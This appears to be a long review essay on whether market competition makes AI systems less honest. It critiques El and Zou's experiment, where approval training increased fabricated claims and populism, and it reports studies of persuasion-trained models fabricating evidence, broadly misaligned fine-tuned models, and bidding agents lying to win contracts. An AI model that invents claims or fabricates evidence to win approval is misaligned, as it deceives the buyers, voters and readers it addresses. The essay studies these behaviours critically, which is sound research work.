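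This exception seems to fit AI-written campaigns and posts, though Dewatripont and Tirole don't discuss them. Voters don't pay for candidates and readers don't pay for posts, so someone who gives up a useful lie can't make up for it by cutting a price. A candidate could offer a popular policy instead, but can't adjust a platform as finely as a shop adjusts a price. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible in politics and on social media than in shops. When the price is fixed, the effect of competition reverses if customers want ethical conduct, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do.

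The other exception arises when an honest seller can't afford the discount. If competition has cut the margin on a watch case to $1, a seller who drops the claim and lowers the price by $2 loses $1 on every sale. In the model, when firms differ in their scruples and competition becomes very intense, they all converge on the standard of the least scrupulous profit-making firm. A single such firm entering a market of non-profits is enough to lower the others' standards. This is close to Shleifer's conclusion, and in both models thin margins cause the decline.

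### Profits worth protecting

The discussion so far has assumed that customers never find out they were cheated. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask what happens when they do. They leave out courts and assume that managers place no value on honesty. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but if a firm cheats one buyer, all buyers hear about it and never buy high-quality goods from that firm again.

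Even perfect word of mouth isn't enough to keep sellers honest. Suppose a silicone phone case costs $15 to make and a plastic one that passes for silicone costs $10. If competition pushes the price of silicone cases down to $15, an honest seller makes no profit and so has no future profit to lose by cheating. A cheat makes $5 a case until buyers find out. Buyers can foresee this and won't pay the silicone price, so the good cases disappear, as in Akerlof's market for lemons.

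Honesty becomes worthwhile if the price includes a margin *m* above the $15. Say each customer buys one case a year and the interest rate is *r*. An honest seller earns *m* per customer every year, which is worth *m*/*r* today. A cheat earns *m* + 5 once, at the end of the year, which is worth (*m* + 5)/(1 + *r*). Honesty pays if the first amount is larger, which works out as

*m* > 5*r*.

At an interest rate of 5%, a margin of 25 cents is enough. Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheating firm can expand its output before buyers notice, which raises the margin needed, but the principle is the same.

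The margin needed to keep a seller honest rises sharply when buyers may not discover the cheating. If the chance of discovery is *q* each year and the seller keeps cheating until discovered, the margin must exceed 5*r*/*q*. That is $2.50 with a 10% chance of discovery and $25 with a 1% chance, which is more than the case costs to make. For a credence claim, *q* is zero, so no margin is large enough.

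Klein and Leffler's result, often cited as showing that markets keep sellers honest, implies that competition can either support or weaken honesty. Customers can threaten to go elsewhere only if there is another seller. But the threat hurts a seller only if the price is well above the costs it could recover by closing down, and strong price competition may remove that gap.

New sellers would normally enter the market and compete the margin away. Klein and Leffler argue that entrants can instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its customers, such as brand advertising or a distinctive shopfront. A seller with 1,000 customers and a 25-cent margin earns $250 a year, worth $5,000 at 5% interest. Entrants will spend up to that amount to establish a brand, so they end up with no excess profit but still have $5,000 at stake, which matches what they could gain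 by cheating. An expensive brand is then a sign of honesty, even if its adverts contain no information.

An online shop set up in an afternoon has no such stake. Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know who the seller is and that a disgraced firm can't return under a new name.

Profits can sometimes keep a seller honest even without repeat purchases. According to *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, it can be enough that some customers recognise poor quality before they pay, because the firm doesn't want to lose those sales. If a share *x* of buyers can tell plastic from silicone, an honest seller earns *m* on every buyer, while a cheat earns *m* + 5 only on the rest. Honesty is more profitable if *x* is greater than 5/(*m* + 5). At a margin of $20, one discerning buyer in five is enough to protect the others. At $5, half the buyers have to be discerning. With no margin, even a large majority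 of discerning buyers can't protect the minority, because the seller makes nothing from selling to them honestly.

All this assumes that a dissatisfied customer can move to something better, which isn't always true for services that learn from their users. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2023), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, model two platforms that compete for users by choosing algorithms that learn what to recommend. The quality of the recommendations depends on the algorithm and how much data users have supplied. They find that competition doesn't fully align the outcome with users' interests, whether the platforms keep their data separate or share it.

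When platforms keep their data separate, a user who moves alone to one with a better algorithm may get worse recommendations, because the algorithm has few other users to learn from. When platforms share data, each would prefer that the other do the experimenting. The paper is about the quality of recommendations and doesn't model lying, but a user with good reason to stay on a platform is also in a poor position to punish it for lying.

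### Rivalry over safety

The most optimistic recent model of AI firms, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), assumes that the firms pay for their systems' mistakes. Its running example is a group of travel agencies that use one provider's language model in their customer-service chatbots. The chatbots save money but sometimes make costly errors, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Events in the model happen in four steps.

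1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The last step uses Cournot competition, a standard model in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. When one firm's costs fall, it sells more and its rivals sell less.

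Each agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*ᵝ.

Here *n* is the amount of safety-training data behind the agency's chatbot. It includes the agency's own examples and the provider's, though the provider's count for less because they fit the agency's work less closely. The cost with perfect training is *a*, the extra cost from imperfect training is *b* when *n* is 1, and *β* determines how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. Take *a* = $10, *b* = $8 and *β* = ½ as an illustration. The cost per sale is $18 with one unit of data, $14 with four, $12 with sixteen and $11 with sixty-four. Each halving of the accident cost takes four times as much data, so at some point the agency stops. If its own training determines the total, it stops at

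*n* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)),

where *λ* is the price of a unit of data and *A* measures how much the agency's profit falls when its cost per sale rises.

Competition affects safety spending through *A*. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. Tsoy therefore finds that the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they set their spending jointly to maximise the industry's profit. For five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas make *A* about 2.3 times what it would be under joint decisions, and with *β* = ½ each chatbot gets about 76% more safety data. The two watch-case sellers exaggerated for the same reason, to win customers from each other.

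Adding competitors can still make chatbots less safe. With more rivals, each agency has a smaller business and less to gain from cutting its cost per sale. In the same illustration, going from two agencies to five reduces the safety data behind each chatbot by about 22%, as long as the agencies' own training determines the total. With many agencies, the provider's spending can determine the total instead, because one improvement to its model benefits all of them. Total safety then rises with the number of agencies. Maximising industry profit also takes less safety investment than maximising customers' benefit and firms' profits together. By the second standard, the five agencies invest slightly too little.

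The provider may underinvest for a different reason, which is that it may collect only part of the benefit of making its model safer. Suppose it could spend $1,000 on training that would save each of five agencies $300. The training is worth doing because it saves $1,500 in total. But if bargaining lets the provider collect only half of that in higher fees, it gets $750, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do it. The agencies would gain by paying for the training together, but each one negotiates separately. Rivalry among the agencies strengthens the provider's incentive to invest because it makes safety more valuable to each of them, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest. If the agencies build on a freely downloadable model instead, no provider earns fees for making it safer, and total safety is generally lower.

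The result depends on *b* being a cost to the agency, and Tsoy assumes that accidents damage the agency's reputation or bring penalties. If the agency bore only a quarter of that cost and customers bore the rest, it would buy about 60% less safety data. If customers bore all of it, *b* would be zero and the agency would have no reason to invest under the formula, no matter how strong the competition. The incentive is even worse for an invented silicone claim, because the claim brings in sales, so training the model not to make it would cost the seller money.

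Tsoy's model therefore excludes premise 4, that most of the harm falls on others, so it is compatible with the pessimistic argument in markets where that premise holds. An appendix adds harm to consumers, but this changes only how much safety would be best for society, not what the firms choose, unless someone makes them pay for the harm. If the law divides a fixed liability differently between provider and agency, the fee adjusts and safety stays the same, much as the size of the herd did in Coase's cattle example.

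Tsoy also limits the model to lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. For example, a travel agency can treat bad advice about cancellations as a running cost. Economists use separate race models for developers whose mistakes could cause far more damage than they could ever pay for.

### Rivals with opposite biases

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a person can get good advice from several AI systems when none of them shares her goals. Its example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's goals include both the patient's recovery and sales of its sponsor's drug.

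An invented example with two drugs, A and B, shows how the biases can cancel. Curing the patient is worth 10 to everyone, and each model gets an extra 12 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The values for a patient who needs drug B are as follows.

| | Doctor prescribes A | Doctor prescribes B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0 | 10 |
| Company A's model | 12 | 10 |
| Company B's model | 0 | 22 |
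| Average of the two models | 6 | 16 |

Company A's model assigns a higher value to the wrong drug than to the right one. But the average of the two models' values is 6 points above the doctor's value whichever drug she prescribes, so it favours the right drug by 10 points, as hers does. The convex hull of a group of models is the set of all weighted averages of their values. Collina and colleagues require that some weighted average match the user's values in every situation, apart from a constant difference and an error of at most *ε*.

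Suppose that 90% of patients need drug B and that neither model reveals which ones do. The doctor then does best to prescribe B to everybody, and she scores 9 on average. Company B's model averages 21, slightly more than the 20.8 it would get if the doctor knew which drug each patient needed. But company A's model averages only 9, and would get 11.2 if she knew. It therefore scores higher by revealing which patients need A, so it is not an equilibrium for both models to stay silent.

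The general proof follows the same logic. The market is in equilibrium when no company can gain by changing how its model responds. Suppose any company could switch to a fully helpful model, and the doctor would then make the best decision. In equilibrium, every company must like the current outcome at least as much as the one that switching would produce. The same must then hold for the weighted average of the companies' preferences, which matches the doctor's own. She therefore already does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, to within 2*ε*.

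This is a real argument that competition can produce honesty without honest competitors, but it requires the doctor to know how each model behaves before she uses it and to draw the right conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues also study a version in which she tries all the models and then uses only the best one. The companies then compete to be chosen, and she again does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model. But she has to be able to measure how good each model's advice was, and she can't do that with a credence claim.

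The rivals' biases must also differ. Competing sellers disagree about whose watch case a shopper should buy, but they all want her to buy one. Every weighted average of their interests leans towards a purchase, so competition may help her choose between cases but not help her realise that she doesn't need one. Likewise, if every developer trains its models to win users' approval, all the models may flatter, and averaging them won't remove the flattery. Elections fit this condition better, since one candidate's gain is the other's loss, but few voters know how truthful each campaign's AI is.

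Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is realistic. They made up to 100 AI "personas" by rewording a prompt and had them judge ethical scenarios and films. The best weighted average of the personas' judgements was substantially closer to a target set than any single persona's were. They found the same when they averaged existing language models' answers to match real people's answers to opinion polls. The best average was bound to do at least as well as the best persona, because it could give that persona all the weight. Rewording a prompt also tends to produce scattered errors, which cancel more easily than a bias that every company has a reason to share.

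### Which conditions matter

The models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different markets. The conditions they assume also interact. The risk of losing a large margin discourages a seller from lying only if someone can discover the lie, and well-informed buyers have little effect if the seller earns nothing from serving them.

Nearly all of these models assume that someone knows how honest the firm is and chooses that level of honesty. This assumption fits tuned AI poorly, because tuning can produce false claims that nobody chose.

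| Condition | Competition is more likely to support honesty when | Competition is more likely to erode honesty when | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The firm pays for its AI's errors, so a safer system lowers its costs | Others pay, so a firm that cuts corners can undercut its rivals | Tsoy; Shleifer |
| Whether buyers can check claims | Buyers learn the truth from using the product, or enough of them can tell before paying | Nobody can check the claim, even afterwards | Klein and Leffler; *Quality-Ensuring Profits* |
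| Repeat custom | Buyers return, share what they learn and know who the seller is | Buyers purchase once, or the seller can reopen under another name | Klein and Leffler |
| Profit margins | Future profits exceed the one-time gain from cheating | Margins are too thin to be worth protecting or to pay for a discount | Klein and Leffler; Dewatripont and Tirole |
| Freedom to change prices | No clear effect: an honest seller can keep its customers by charging less | The price is fixed, or there is none, as with votes and free posts | Dewatripont and Tirole |
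| Rivals' interests | Rivals' biases cancel out and users know how each system behaves | All the rivals gain from the same falsehood | Collina and colleagues |

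## The training experiment with simulated buyers, voters and readers

The silicone watch case came from an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*, in which nobody decided how honest the model would be. El and Zou released the paper in October 2025, and it is on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest conferences. They conclude that market pressure can systematically erode alignment, but their detailed results support the weaker claim that training on an audience's approval made some kinds of false or inflammatory statement more common. The increases were often small and varied with the model and the audience, and the design can't isolate the effect of having a competitor.

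### Writing for a simulated audience

El and Zou gave two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, three writing tasks. The models wrote one-paragraph sales pitches from Amazon electronics listings, short campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from CNN or Daily Mail articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

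Every prompt told the model to keep to the facts supplied. The influencer's prompt, for example, called for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". The models still made false claims, but because every prompt included the instruction, the experiment doesn't show how many false claims it prevented.

OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini played all twenty members of the simulated audience, each with the persona of a film character. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who has to get back to her aunt and uncle, and the bitter British actor from *Galaxy Quest* who hates being typecast. Each persona read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose between them. It never saw the listing, biography or article the messages were based on, so it could not check their claims.

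One of the products was a refurbished Samsung Galaxy Watch Active2. The listing's title mentions water resistance, GPS and an aluminium bezel, but the description covers only Amazon's scheme for refurbished goods. A model that has to sell the watch while staying true to the description therefore has very little information to use.

The model twice writes some private reasoning followed by a pitch. In an invented example, one pitch for a watch keeps to the product's title, and the other adds that the battery lasts for days. Thirteen of the twenty customers, including Dorothy, prefer the second pitch. The researchers keep the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it.

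The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, then adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −E[log *π*(*w* | *a*)].

Here *a* is the listing, *w* is the winning reasoning and pitch, and *π*(*w* | *a*) is the probability that the model would write *w* when given *a*. E is the average over all the training products. The logarithm turns the probability of the text into a sum with one term per word. A word the model considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to the loss and a word it considered 90% likely adds 0.11, so reducing the loss makes the winning words more probable. The formula has no term for truth, so it treats "lasts for days" like any other phrase.

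The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the customers wrote:

loss = −E[log *π*(*w* | *a*)] − *λ*E[log *π*(*t*₁ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂) + … + log *π*(*t*₂₀ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)].

The two pitches are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the customers' comments are *t*₁ to *t*₂₀, and *λ*, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight given to the comments. A comment can identify what the customer liked about a pitch, whereas a vote credits the pitch as a whole. If a customer writes that a long battery life would be useful, for example, the model learns that customers notice battery life. This may be why the explicit silicone claim appeared only after text feedback, although a single example can't establish that.

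During testing, the model writes messages rather than predicting comments, so text feedback helps only if what the model learns about the audience makes its messages more persuasive. The gains were modest. In direct contests, models trained with text feedback beat those trained by rejection fine-tuning by an average of 0.19 percentage points in sales, 1.16 in elections and 1.55 on social media.

### Wins and harms

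El and Zou measured success by the excess win rate, which is how many percentage points above 50% a model's win rate is in head-to-head choices against another model. To count harms, they used probes, which are prompts that have GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judge whether a message contains a given kind of harm. GPT-4o was given each message together with its source text. They ran every probe three times and averaged the results.

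In the table, "false claims" means misrepresentation in sales and invented numbers in the other two tasks. Each trained model competed against its own untrained version.

| Task | Model and training method | Excess win rate (points) | False claims, before → after | Other harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57.1%) | |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | |
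| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% (+5.7%) | |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) | |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22.3%) | Populism 26.69% → 30.01% (+12.5%) |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | Populism 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | Populism 23.02% → 24.45% (+6.2%) |
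| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | Populism 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% (+139.2%) | Unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.69% (+5.6%) |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | Unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% (−14.7%) | Unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.24% (+26.5%) |
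| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) | Unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Harm rose in 18 of these 20 comparisons, which is the best evidence for El and Zou's thesis. The figures in their abstract are less reliable.

The abstract pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is Llama's excess win rate after rejection fine-tuning, so its pitches won 56.26% of the choices. Total sales couldn't increase, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback, which produced a smaller gain in win rate.

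The abstract's election figures come from two different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share is from Llama trained with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. Qwen's vote share rose by only 2.41 points. Mixing the models doesn't always strengthen the thesis, since Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, more than Qwen's. Only the social media figures all come from one model trained with one method.

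The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing also amounts to only three or four extra pitches out of 1,024. In two of the three runs, the judge flagged 26 pitches from each model. The whole rise comes from the other run, in which it flagged 28 from the trained model and 18 from the untrained one. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, two batches of pitches with the same underlying rate of deception could easily differ by seven flagged pitches.

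The 188.6% rise in disinformation is much better supported. Qwen's posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, too large a change to be explained by chance in the sampling of posts. Llama's fell from about 80 to 57, while its posts became more popular. So the audience did not consistently favour invented numbers, and even after training, Qwen invented them less often than Llama.

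El and Zou average the four relative changes in social media disinformation to get a rise of 71.1%. Qwen's low starting rate has a large effect on this average. Across both models' posts combined, the share with invented numbers rises from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of 11%.

They also report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases. Each case covers one model and one kind of harm, so it compares only the original model and two trained versions, and strong correlations are easy to find among three points. Their chart covering two audiences includes only combinations in which success and harm both rose, though they say so and give the full results in tables. The relation is hard to see in the sales results, where the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, Qwen's 57.1%, came with a gain in success of only 0.08 points.

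### Why one round of selection has a limited effect

The changes are small partly because El and Zou trained each model on the winners of a single round. If 2% of messages contain an invention, slightly under 4% of pairs include at least one, so even if those messages always won, their share among the kept messages could at most double. In the earlier watch-case arithmetic, the effects became large only after ten rounds.

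The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how well messages with made-up claims did with the audience, assuming the tuned models reproduced the mix of messages that won. On that assumption, Llama's sales pitches with misrepresentations beat clean pitches about 53% of the time, and its campaign speeches with invented numbers won about 64% of the time. Its social media posts with invented numbers lost about 58% of the time.

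Qwen's posts don't fit this account, because their share of invented numbers more than doubled. Some of the increase may be due to chance. Qwen may also have learned a more specific, news-like style that makes invented figures more likely, or fine-tuning may have made it less faithful to its source regardless of what the audience liked. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would have separated these explanations, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones and with each other.

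### A different audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with twenty demographic profiles in place of the film characters. Each profile gave only a randomly chosen age, sex, education level, income band and urban or rural location. Win rates rose again, mostly by larger amounts, but the harms were less consistent.

| Harm | Average relative change, film characters | Average relative change, demographic profiles |
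|---|---|---|
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |

El and Zou take this as support for their thesis, but add that disinformation and unsafe encouragement depend on how they specify the audience. They suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to people of every age and income, whereas the other harms may appeal to people with particular worldviews and life experiences, which the bare profiles left out.

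That could be right, but the untrained models' results suggest a simpler explanation, which is chance or some incidental difference between the runs. An untrained model has learned nothing from either audience, and its writing prompt doesn't describe one, so its harm rate should be about the same in both sets of runs. Yet the untrained Llama put invented numbers in 7.78% of its posts in one set and 5.86% in the other. Its rate of populist speeches was 23.02% in one and 20.87% in the other, a difference of about 2.2 points. Training on the film characters' votes raised Llama's populism by less than that. The variation between runs is evidently as large as many of the changes in the main results.

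Two findings hold up fairly well in this comparison. Populism rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, and it rose by more than a fifth in both of the Qwen combinations that used the demographic profiles. After training with text feedback, 4.79% of Qwen's posts contained invented numbers with either audience, well above the untrained rates of 1.66% and 2.70%. Misrepresentation in sales also rose in all eight combinations, but the counts are so small that there is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

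The demographic results weaken the idea that success requires harm. With the film characters, Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, while its misrepresentation rose by 57.1% and 39.6%. With the demographic profiles, it gained 3.99 and 7.75 points in sales, and its misrepresentation rose by only 8.5% and 6.0%.

### How much of the winning depends on false claims

Premise 5, that restraint puts a deployer at a competitive disadvantage, depends on how much of a tuned model's advantage remains after screening for false claims. El and Zou didn't measure this, but their results put a limit on the sales a deployer would lose through restraint.

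After rejection fine-tuning, the judge found misrepresentation in 2.41% of Llama's pitches. If the seller replaced all of these with honest ones, its win rate would fall by at most 2.41 points, which would happen only if every flagged pitch had won and every replacement lost. Llama's advantage was 6.26 points, so at least 3.85 would remain. If flagged pitches won 70% of the time and their replacements 55%, the win rate would fall by only about 0.4 points. Judging by these flags alone, the trained model won mainly by writing pitches that customers preferred for reasons other than misrepresentation.

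Under the same worst case, Qwen keeps at least 2.7 points of its 7.51-point gain on social media. The method gives no useful limit for elections, because the judge flagged 24% to 30% of the trained models' speeches as populist, enough to account for the entire gain in votes. A candidate who avoided populist language might lose most of the benefit of tuning, or none of it.

El and Zou also tested sales pitches on people. They showed participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou cite this match in reply to the objection that simulated customers don't behave like real ones.

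It is a fair reply about persuasiveness, but the reported *p*-value of 0.00016 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It was calculated as if the 925 choices were independent, but 19 people judged each pair, and a pitch that appeals to one reader will often appeal to others. If choices about the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error roughly doubles and the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

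The test gives almost no evidence about deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been flagged for false claims, so such claims can't explain much of the participants' preference. Participants also never received the products, so they had no chance to be disappointed by them. El and Zou did not run the election and social media tasks with people, though other researchers have measured how AI-written messages affect real voters.

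### What the judge counted

Some of the probes' definitions of harm fit the argument better than others. In elections and on social media, "disinformation" means any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the prompt, so it includes true statistics the model remembers from its training but excludes false statements without numbers. In El and Zou's example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. After training with text feedback, the model wrote that the attack had killed 80. That is inaccurate and the sort of change a reader wouldn't notice, but it could as easily be careless rounding as an attempt to make the story more dramatic.

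The misrepresentation probe, by contrast, may have led the judge to miss some false pitches. Its wording comes from the ban on deceptive practices in the Federal Trade Commission Act, and it covers text that recommends, instructs, justifies or minimises such conduct. An advert that lies about a product's material deceives buyers without recommending deception. If the judge missed such adverts, both the harm and the loss from screening it out would be larger than the figures imply.

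El and Zou checked the judge by labelling 100 messages themselves, 20 for each probe. Their labels matched the judge's on 18 of 20 messages for each of four probes, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement, which they say is often indirect and hard to identify. This is a reasonable spot check, but 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 99%, and errors on that scale could obscure a change of a few pitches in a thousand.

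Counting populism as misalignment is the most contestable choice. The probe checks for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", and after training it described him as standing against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The later version is more divisive, but some candidates do campaign this way. David Kustoff, a candidate in the dataset, promises in his biography to fight regulations that are "crushing small businesses" and to challenge how Washington works. A speech faithful to that biography could easily trigger the probe.

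El and Zou reply that populist rhetoric oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions on no factual basis and divides people into "us versus them". They concede that it can express genuine public feeling, but object to a model adopting it merely because it wins approval. Populist rhetoric may therefore harm democratic debate, but it isn't dishonesty, and a voter might regard a populist speech as an accurate account of what the candidate thinks. The populism result is the most consistent in the experiment, but it is the least relevant to whether competition makes AI less truthful.

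### Audiences and models outside the experiment

El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications and that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style. But they argue that simulation may come closer to reality as people delegate their shopping to AI assistants. If an assistant chooses the watch case, a seller who trains against simulated customers is training against something like the real buyer.

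This is a good point about where markets may be heading, but a real shopping assistant could still check a claim against the manufacturer's specifications or other buyers' reviews. The simulated customers couldn't, so the experiment fits credence claims, which buyers can't easily verify even after purchase, much better than claims about the material of a watch case.

The models were also small. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) gives some reason to think size isn't decisive, because misaligned messages among twelve AI traders were unrelated to how capable the models were. But those models had not had the same training, so the result doesn't show how a stronger model would respond to that training.

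El and Zou also tested a third writer, gpt-4o-mini, which they tuned through OpenAI's service. With the film characters, it gained 8.08 points in sales after rejection fine-tuning and 6.38 after text feedback. On social media, it gained 1.66 points with one method and lost 1.00 with the other. Their tables of harms cover only Qwen and Llama. There are no election results for gpt-4o-mini because OpenAI rejected that job over the subject of its training data. Such a rejection is a barrier for campaigns that depend on OpenAI's models, but not for those that use a downloaded model. Blocking jobs by topic also doesn't stop a sales model from learning to invent product features.

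### Persuasion training without a rival

El and Zou never varied the number of competitors. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained a model to persuade one listener, with no opponent and no alternative message for the listener to choose. This is the closest thing to a test of training for approval without competition.

The cases came from historical criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince another model, the juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch. Its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Training used GRPO, a method in which the model attempts the same case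 several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. Training ran for 100 steps, so the model kept learning from the results of its newer arguments.

Qwen3-8B raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction, which began at 10%, by 37 points before training and by 86 points after it. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrications also became more common when the researchers had the trained models promote house viewings and give nutrition advice, two new settings. Wei and colleagues tracked 42 persuasion strategies, and false information, misrepresentation and coercive pressure were among those most strongly associated with changes in the juror's belief. Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, also did well, but the reward didn't distinguish them from the dishonest ones.

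This is strong evidence that approval is enough. It also suggests that El and Zou's increases were modest partly because they trained so briefly, since the effects of selection compound with repeated feedback. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks, rewards and methods of counting falsehoods differ.

The model also used false information more often after training against a stubborn juror, doing so in nearly all trials, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. If rivals make an audience harder to persuade, they might also push models toward using false information. Wei and colleagues didn't test that, and an opposing lawyer who could point to the evidence might equally have made fabrication a losing strategy.

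The researchers also asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. Later versions were worse at recognising the same fabrications, and all versions did worse when asked mid-argument than outside it. Some of the falsehoods were therefore closer to mistakes than to lies. Telling a model to be honest does little to prevent these, because it can't leave out a false claim that it fails to recognise. Teaching the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably help either. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a reward penalty for misalignment worked best.

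Other training experiments give mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training either an AI buyer or an AI seller to bargain over a price moved the price in that agent's favour and lowered its honesty as rated by a judge, again without a second seller. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of GRPO. Its agents handled cases, such as refund requests, where the business's interests conflicted with the customer's. Training for a goal that deception could serve doesn't always produce more deception, at least not that quickly.

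### Two meanings of "emergent misalignment"

El and Zou's subtitle uses the phrase "emergent misalignment", which usually refers to a more alarming result from earlier in 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. This narrow training led to broad misbehaviour on tasks unrelated to code. The model said that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

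El and Zou use "emergent" to describe harm that appears as a by-product of training for something else. They checked models trained on pitches for misrepresentation in their pitches, and models trained on posts for invented numbers in their posts. They didn't test whether a model tuned to sell watch cases would also give malicious advice or lie about its own behaviour.

Such spillover is possible. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and fits the training data better, which helps explain why a model might become misaligned everywhere instead of only on the task it was trained on. But that finding concerns training on harmful examples, such as code made insecure by design. In El and Zou's sales task, the judge flagged only about one or two pitches in a hundred before training,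 so nearly all the winning pitches that the models learned from were probably harmless. Wei and colleagues did see fabrications rise when they moved their prosecutor models to house viewings and nutrition advice, but this is a limited form of spillover, because the new tasks also involved persuasion and the bad behaviour was the same.

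## Experiments in which AI sellers compete, with and without penalties for lying

In the training experiments, sellers did not have to respond to competitors and faced no penalty for false claims. Other researchers have put AI sellers into simulated markets together, and some have added penalties for lying. Nearly all of these sellers are existing language models following a written prompt, so the results suggest how an ordinary model might behave if a shop used it without tuning.

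### Whether lying wins

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, ranging from technology consulting to retail services. Each bidder received a private profile of its real abilities, costs and delivery times. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bids, and the auditor, which compared the bids with the profiles. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

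Even when the prompt didn't mention deception, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. Yet the six models won only 2% to 10% of the contracts, far below the 50% that an evenly matched bidder could expect, apparently because their real profiles were too weak. When the prompt explicitly allowed deception, a larger share of their statements contained falsehoods, but no model's win rate changed by more than four percentage points.

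Each model then reviewed a session, wrote down what it had learned and rewrote its own instructions. After one revision, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% when the prompt allowed deception, and from 8% to 44% when the prompt didn't mention it. The other five models improved by 16 to 42 percentage points.

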